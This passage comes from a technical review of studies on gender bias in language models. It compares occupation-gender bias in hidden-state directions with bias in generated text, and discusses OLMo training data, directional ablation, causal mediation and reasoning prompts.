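Here $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the probabilities of pronoun $g$ under two versions of the prompt. If the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under the first version and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 under the second, the difference is 0.4, because 40% of the total probability has moved from "he" to the other two pronouns.

For most models the average was around 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, although it barely affected Llama-3.1-8B. The probability typically shifted from "he" towards "they". Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned to write more neutrally when a prompt resembles a test of gender bias. They do not claim that the models are aware of being tested, since patterns learned from the training text would be enough to produce this behaviour.

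Some of the changes to the prompts were substantial, however. In one task, the prompt that did not mention gender asked for the first "word" that came to mind, while the other asked for the first "gendered pronoun". Different answers to these questions are to be expected, but it is more surprising that asking about gender produced more of the neutral "they". Only 1.5% of the continuations that began with "they" later gave the person's gender, so "they" seldom just delayed a gendered word.

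When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published benchmarks, the bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed direction. When Su and colleagues swapped the order of "men" and "women" in their question about places, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of "men" answers differed from its share with the other wordings by an average of 0.55. A comparison that uses only one option order for a base and a tuned model could therefore largely measure how each responds to the order.

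Averaging over many prompts, as OccuGender does with its 50, reduces this problem. But if all the prompts look like tests and tuned models write differently because of it, the average will still be a poor measure of how they write in ordinary use.

### Short tests and realistic requests

Lum and colleagues tested whether short, artificial tests predict bias in the kind of text people ask for. They used three sizes of Llama 2 chat and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The short tests were WinoBias questions and the probabilities of male and female words after openings such as "accountant is". They then asked the models for longer text about the same 40 occupations: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, personas of people using a product, and paragraphs for learners of English.

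The 13-billion-parameter Llama was the least biased of the three Llama models on every short test. In the longer texts, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, one for the learner paragraphs and one for the bedtime stories. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine on average. Results on the longer tasks also agreed poorly with each other, so a good score for personas would not guarantee a good score for stories.

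The nine comparisons all use the same three sizes of one model, which is too small a sample to rule out a modest relationship. The Flan-PaLM results were similar, though. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for real-world bias.

Bouchouchi and colleagues based their learner texts and bedtime stories on this work to test whether debiasing by fine-tuning carried over to realistic requests. They worded each request in six ways and sampled ten texts of up to 100 tokens for each wording.

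Polarization fell from 0.28 to 0.08 in the learner texts, but there was no comparable fall in the bedtime stories. In the stories, the spread of the professions along the gender direction and the correlation between the vectors and the text also remained high. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that tests in structured formats may overestimate how well debiasing works. They report these tasks only for Llama, so the contrast between learner texts and stories might not hold for other models.

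The training data could explain the contrast, because a few simple sentences for learners resemble the short items in bias benchmarks more than a story does. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have mainly taught the model to avoid revealing gender. That is easy in a short description of a nurse's day but awkward in a bedtime story, which usually has a hero called "he" or "she".

The bias score cannot distinguish between avoiding gender and balancing it, because it is the product of two quantities:

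$$\mathrm{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F+n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}\times\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M}$$

The first fraction is the share of texts that reveal a gender, and the second is the balance between women and men in those texts. The score for "electrician" on the short prompts changed from −0.90 to −0.17. This could happen if the number of texts about men fell from 54 of 60 to 10, with the rest neutral both times. It could also happen if all 60 texts revealed a gender both times, but were split between 35 men and 25 women afterwards. In the first case, every electrician whose gender was revealed would still be a man, so the stereotype could return in full when a request called for a gendered character.

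Making more texts neutral would lower the polarization score but would not by itself lower Lum and colleagues' scores, because they drop texts without gendered pronouns. Refusals can have the same effect. In the test of places, GPT-4 declined about a quarter of the questions, but its answers to the rest still significantly favoured one gender in 55 of the 62 places.

### Which output measures an embedding measure should match

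A gender direction estimated from hidden states gives each job a position relative to other jobs. It should therefore predict how the gender of characters differs between jobs, and there is no reason to expect it to predict every other kind of bias in the text:

| Output measure | Comparable embedding measure |
|---|---|
| Order of jobs by the gender of their characters | Order of the jobs' latent scores |
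| Size of the differences between jobs, in texts that reveal a gender | Spread of the latent scores |
| Overall share of women | Average latent score, if its scale and zero point are the same in both models |
| Share of texts that reveal a gender | None based on the gender direction alone |
| Words used to describe women and men | Distances between those descriptive words and gender words |

Odds are safer than percentages for comparing the size of the differences, because percentages bunch together near 0 and 100. The odds correspond to the slope $b$ in the earlier equation, which a general preference for female characters does not affect. The scores should also come from the same task, since a model that writes highly stereotyped stories could still score low on job advice.

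Most studies that compare base and tuned models did not measure vectors, so their disagreements are not evidence that bias in embeddings differs from bias in text. Bouchouchi and colleagues measured both, and their existing labels could distinguish writing that avoids gender from writing that mentions women and men equally. If the tuned Llama's few gendered learner texts still ranked professions by gender as before, fine-tuning would have taught it to mention gender less often without weakening the stereotype. Testing this would require many more texts, because a profession with ten gendered texts out of sixty gives only a rough estimate of the balance between women and men.

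## Whether the encoded gender direction causes the biased text

When the same occupations are associated with women in a model's hidden states and in its text, there are two possible explanations. The position of "nurse" along the gender direction may affect whether the model writes "she". Or the training text, which often pairs nurses with women, may have produced both associations separately, without one causing the other.

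A model has no access to its training text during generation, so even under the common-source explanation, the association must reach the output through the hidden states, but through some part of them other than the gender direction. Editing the gender direction would then leave the text as biased as before.

Latent scores and output scores can be highly correlated just because both depend on the training text. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.9 with the share of women in the training text about each occupation, and the two have no other connection. Their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the training text instead affected the output only through the latent scores, and both links had a correlation of 0.9, the correlation of 0.81 would be between the training text and the output. A researcher with all three measurements could therefore distinguish the two explanations,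 provided the measurements contained little error.

### Gender and occupations in OLMo's training text

The first OLMo models were trained on Dolma, a public dataset of three trillion tokens. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, compared Dolma with the output of OLMo 7B. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "uncle". They then gave the model 23 prompts about each occupation and looked for the same gendered words in its responses, discarding any text that mentioned both genders or neither.

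Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in the Dolma sample. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The base model's output correlated strongly with these shares for every prompt type and sampling setting, which is the best evidence for the common-source explanation. The output of the two tuned versions correlated only moderately.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the share of women in the output and their share in Dolma. OLMo 7B SFT was trained on example instructions and responses, and OLMo 7B Instruct also had preference training.

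| Occupations | OLMo 7B (base) | OLMo 7B SFT | OLMo 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| All 220 occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The base model wrote about women even less often than they appear in the Dolma corpus, so it did not simply reproduce the corpus. The tuned models wrote about women far more often, but the increase was much smaller for repair and construction work than for science. Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the base model completed openings such as "On a typical day, the mechanic", while the tuned models answered requests to describe a person.

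Gadhia and colleagues looked for the source of a similar shift in OLMo 3. Compared with the base model, the odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on instructions and responses, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after the final stage. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the increase over the base model is much more certain than the differences between the stages. The odds that a story was about a woman were still more than a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters.

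The instruction data does not easily explain this shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common in it than male ones, and most mentions of the study's 15 occupations were associated with men. If the model had copied the overall balance of gendered words, the odds would have risen by a factor of about 1.08, not 2.31. But total counts are a crude measure, because the stories in the instruction data could be mostly about women even if the rest is not. Here too, the base and tuned models received different prompts.

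The common-source explanation is therefore more convincing for stereotypes a model learns in pretraining than for what tuning adds. But Thaler and colleagues did not measure hidden states, so they had only one of the three correlations needed to separate the explanations. Corpus and output would also be strongly linked if the training text created the gender direction and the model then used that direction when generating text.

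### Deleting the direction while the model runs

An experiment can settle more than another correlation would. If the model uses the gender direction, deleting it should change the text, and if the direction is idle, nothing should happen. Bouchouchi and colleagues did this with directional ablation, which replaces each hidden state $h^{l}$ at layer $l$ with

$$\tilde h^{l}=h^{l}-(h^{l}\cdot v^{l})\,v^{l}$$

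where $v^{l}$ is that layer's gender direction. This is the same deletion as in static embeddings, but Bouchouchi and colleagues applied it to every token at every layer during generation, so that a later layer could not restore what an earlier deletion had removed.

In a two-dimensional example, the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden state for "My friend is a nurse" is (2, 1). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the hidden state leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the gender direction and still contains whatever was encoded about nurses in other directions.

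In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before debiasing fine-tuning, ablation cut the polarization score for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as fine-tuning had brought it. The instruction to write in line with old-fashioned gender roles had brought stereotypes back in the fine-tuned model, and ablation cut the score under that instruction from 0.39 to 0.11. Ablation also substantially reduced polarization in the bedtime stories, where fine-tuning had failed.

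These large effects would be hard to explain if the gender direction played no part in writing. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that the correlation between the two levels reflects a functional link, and that associations remaining after fine-tuning help bring the stereotypes back. The results support the claim that the model needs something in that direction to write polarized text, but it is less clear whether that something is the stereotype.

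### What else the deletion removes

The researchers built the direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he", so it captures gender in general, including gender that the text states outright. In the example, suppose that the hidden state is (3.2, 2.6) when the prompt says the nurse is a woman and (−1, −3) when it says the nurse is a man. Deleting the gender direction turns both into (0.8, −0.6), the same vector as for the nurse of unstated gender. This removes the stereotype, but the model can also no longer tell a woman from a man.

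The problem is most acute at the last layer, where the model turns a hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the gap between the scores of two words is

$$z_{\text{she}}-z_{\text{he}}=\tilde h\cdot(u_{\text{she}}-u_{\text{he}})$$

where $u_{\text{she}}$ and $u_{\text{he}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two words. If their difference points along the gender direction, the gap is zero after ablation whatever the sentence is about. "He" would be as likely as "she" even after "My sister is a nurse, and". The real direction will not match this difference exactly, but the closer the match, the less the result reveals about where the stereotype came from. Even a stereotype stored in an entirely different part of the model would have to pass through this last step to become a pronoun.

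A model without usable gender information might use gendered pronouns at random or leave them out. Either would lower the polarization score, even if the stereotype remained. For example, if 55 of the 60 continuations about each profession were neutral after ablation and the other five all followed the stereotype, each profession would score 5/60 in one direction or the other. With equal numbers of stereotypically male and female professions, polarization would be 0.08, the same as the reported value, even though every gendered continuation was stereotyped.

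Three controls would help to decide between these readings:

| Control | Result if the deletion mainly removes the stereotype | Result that would undermine this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neutral continuations after ablation | Similar to before | Much higher |
| Ablation of random directions | Polarization stays near 0.44 | Polarization falls as well |
| Prompts that state a gender, such as "My sister is a nurse" | The model still writes "she" | The model writes "he", or avoids pronouns |

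Bouchouchi and colleagues report none of these for the ablated model. They could calculate the neutral share from their existing labels. They used random directions only as a baseline for latent polarization and did not delete them. All their main prompts leave the person's gender open. Their tests of general knowledge and instruction-following compare the models before and after fine-tuning, not before and after ablation.

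The random-direction control is also fairly easy to pass, because deleting a random direction would probably change very little. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average about 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length. An and colleagues found that projections onto a random direction predicted the gender of first names in Llama no better than guessing. A harder control would delete a direction that the model evidently uses for something else, such as the difference between singular and plural nouns. If that didn't change the gender the model assigns to nurses and electricians, general damage would be a much less likely explanation for the fall in polarization.

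### Other ways of building the direction

The effect of deleting the gender direction also depends on how researchers estimate it. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) gave eight open chat and instruction-tuned models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence indicated. They subtracted the probability of a male answer from that of a female answer, and used the root mean square of these differences as the bias score. A score of 0 means the model never favoured either answer.

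They computed one direction as the average hidden state for sentences that the model rated female minus the average for those it rated male. For the other, they subtracted the average for neutral sentences from each hidden state and gave more weight to sentences that the model rated strongly male or female. They deleted each direction at a single layer, which they chose separately for each model.

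| Model | Bias score, no deletion | After deleting the plain difference | After deleting the weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In Llama, projections onto the plain difference correlated at 0.84 with the model's answers, but deleting that direction lowered the bias score by only 8%. In Mistral-Nemo, the correlation was similar, at 0.89, but deletion lowered the score by 88%. A high correlation between hidden states and output therefore does not reliably predict the effect of deletion. The larger effect that Bouchouchi and colleagues found in Llama could be due to a better direction, to deletion at every layer instead of one, or to the different task.

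The near-zero scores in this table suggest that deletion removes gender even when a sentence states it, which would make it a poor way to repair a chatbot. Cyberey and colleagues replaced gendered words with neutral ones in half of their dataset, but most sentences in the other half still stated a gender. A model that understands those sentences should strongly favour one answer. If it did so with full confidence for even one sentence in a hundred, the score would be at least 0.1. Mistral-Nemo's score of 0.02 means that it had almost entirely stopped distinguishing women from men, whether or not the sentence stated a gender. This is a success by the researchers' definition, because they count as gender bias any difference in predictions that comes from how the model represents femininity and masculinity.

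*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) raises a related problem for languages whose nouns have grammatical gender. If social stereotypes contaminate the estimated grammatical direction, deleting it can also erase gender information that an occupation word should keep. The paper proposes checking whether masculine and feminine job titles remain distinguishable after the deletion. But its formula projects the edited vectors onto the deleted direction, so the projections are always zero, whether or not the titles remain distinguishable. Testing the model's answers to sentences that state a gender avoids this flaw.

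### Swapping parts of the computation

Researchers can also replace one part of a model's computation with its value from another sentence, a smaller change than deleting gender everywhere. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) developed this approach on GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1.

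To find out which parts of the model carry this difference, Vig and colleagues kept the sentence about the nurse but set some neurons, the individual entries of a hidden state, to the values they would have had for "man". If $y$ is the ratio of "he" to "she" and $z$ is the chosen set of neurons, the indirect effect for this sentence is

$$\frac{y(\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{nurse}})}-1$$

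For example, if swapping a set of neurons raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.70, the indirect effect would be 4. The researchers averaged such effects over 2,873 sentences, made from 169 professions and 17 templates. They changed neurons only at the profession word, so the rest of the model could still process gender normally when predicting a pronoun.

The strongest effects came from neurons in the embedding layer and the first hidden layer, and effects rose slightly again in the middle of the network. Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons matched the effect of changing them all. This fits the finding that latent scores already correlate with the generated text in the earliest layers of Llama, and also shows that changes to early layers can alter the output.

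The results for attention were different. Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads, which control how much a token's vector draws on each earlier token. Vig and colleagues tested these heads on WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", comparing the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They replaced the attention weights with those from the same sentence after changing "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Gender thus enters through the word vectors, and a few heads in the middle layers link the pronoun to an occupation.

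Replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" had an average effect of 0.12 in a version of GPT-2 with random weights, compared with 112 in the trained model of the same size. Training therefore creates the sensitivity to gender, as the common-source explanation requires, but the swaps show that particular hidden states then carry it to the output. The two explanations are compatible about where the stereotype comes from and conflict only over whether the measured direction helps carry it to the output.

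Replacing the neuron values of "nurse" with those of "man" inserts an explicit gender, so the swap experiment shows that those neurons can carry gender to a pronoun. It does not prove that the model's own stereotype about nurses reaches the pronoun through the same neurons. A closer test would give "nurse" the values of "electrician", since neither word states a gender. In Llama, researchers could limit the swap to the component along the gender direction at the occupation word. If "he" became more likely for the nurse while the model still wrote "she" for somebody's sister, the direction would be carrying the stereotype.

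Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used similar interventions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft on race and mortgage decisions. They found that a model's internal differences between groups could change its decisions even though its ordinary outputs were equal across those groups.

### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers, is another way to test whether the hidden states change when the output does. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five open models with four sets of multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one and an option such as "Cannot be determined", which was always correct.

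Reasoning had a mixed effect on the answers. On BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, it raised Llama-3-8B's share of correct answers from 43% to 76% and Mistral-7B's from 64% to 95%. But on SocioEconomicQA, a newer set of questions, the share for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, fell from 85% to 68%. Explicitly biased statements appeared in the reasoning only on the newer questions, so the researchers suspect that the models had seen the older benchmarks in training.

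Pearman and colleagues measured how much each attention head in three Qwen-based models favoured the stereotyped option over the anti-stereotyped one. Certain clusters of heads favoured whichever option the model then chose, and reasoning made attention more balanced overall. They also trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the model would pick the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or "unknown" option. Most probes outside the earliest layers predicted this well, with or without reasoning. They conclude that gender bias remains embedded in the hidden states and that reasoning corrects it only superficially.

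The probe results do not support such a strong conclusion. A model computes its answer from its hidden states, so they must contain information about that answer. A probe trained to predict the answer should therefore succeed even on questions unrelated to gender, and even in a model that always chose correctly for good reasons. A better probe would predict the stereotypical gender of an occupation, as in the coreference experiment by Orgad and colleagues. The attention results are also correlational, since the researchers observed the attention heads without changing them. Vig and colleagues' method could test for causation by inserting hidden states from a run without reasoning into a run with reasoning, one layer at a time, to see where the stereotyped answer returns.
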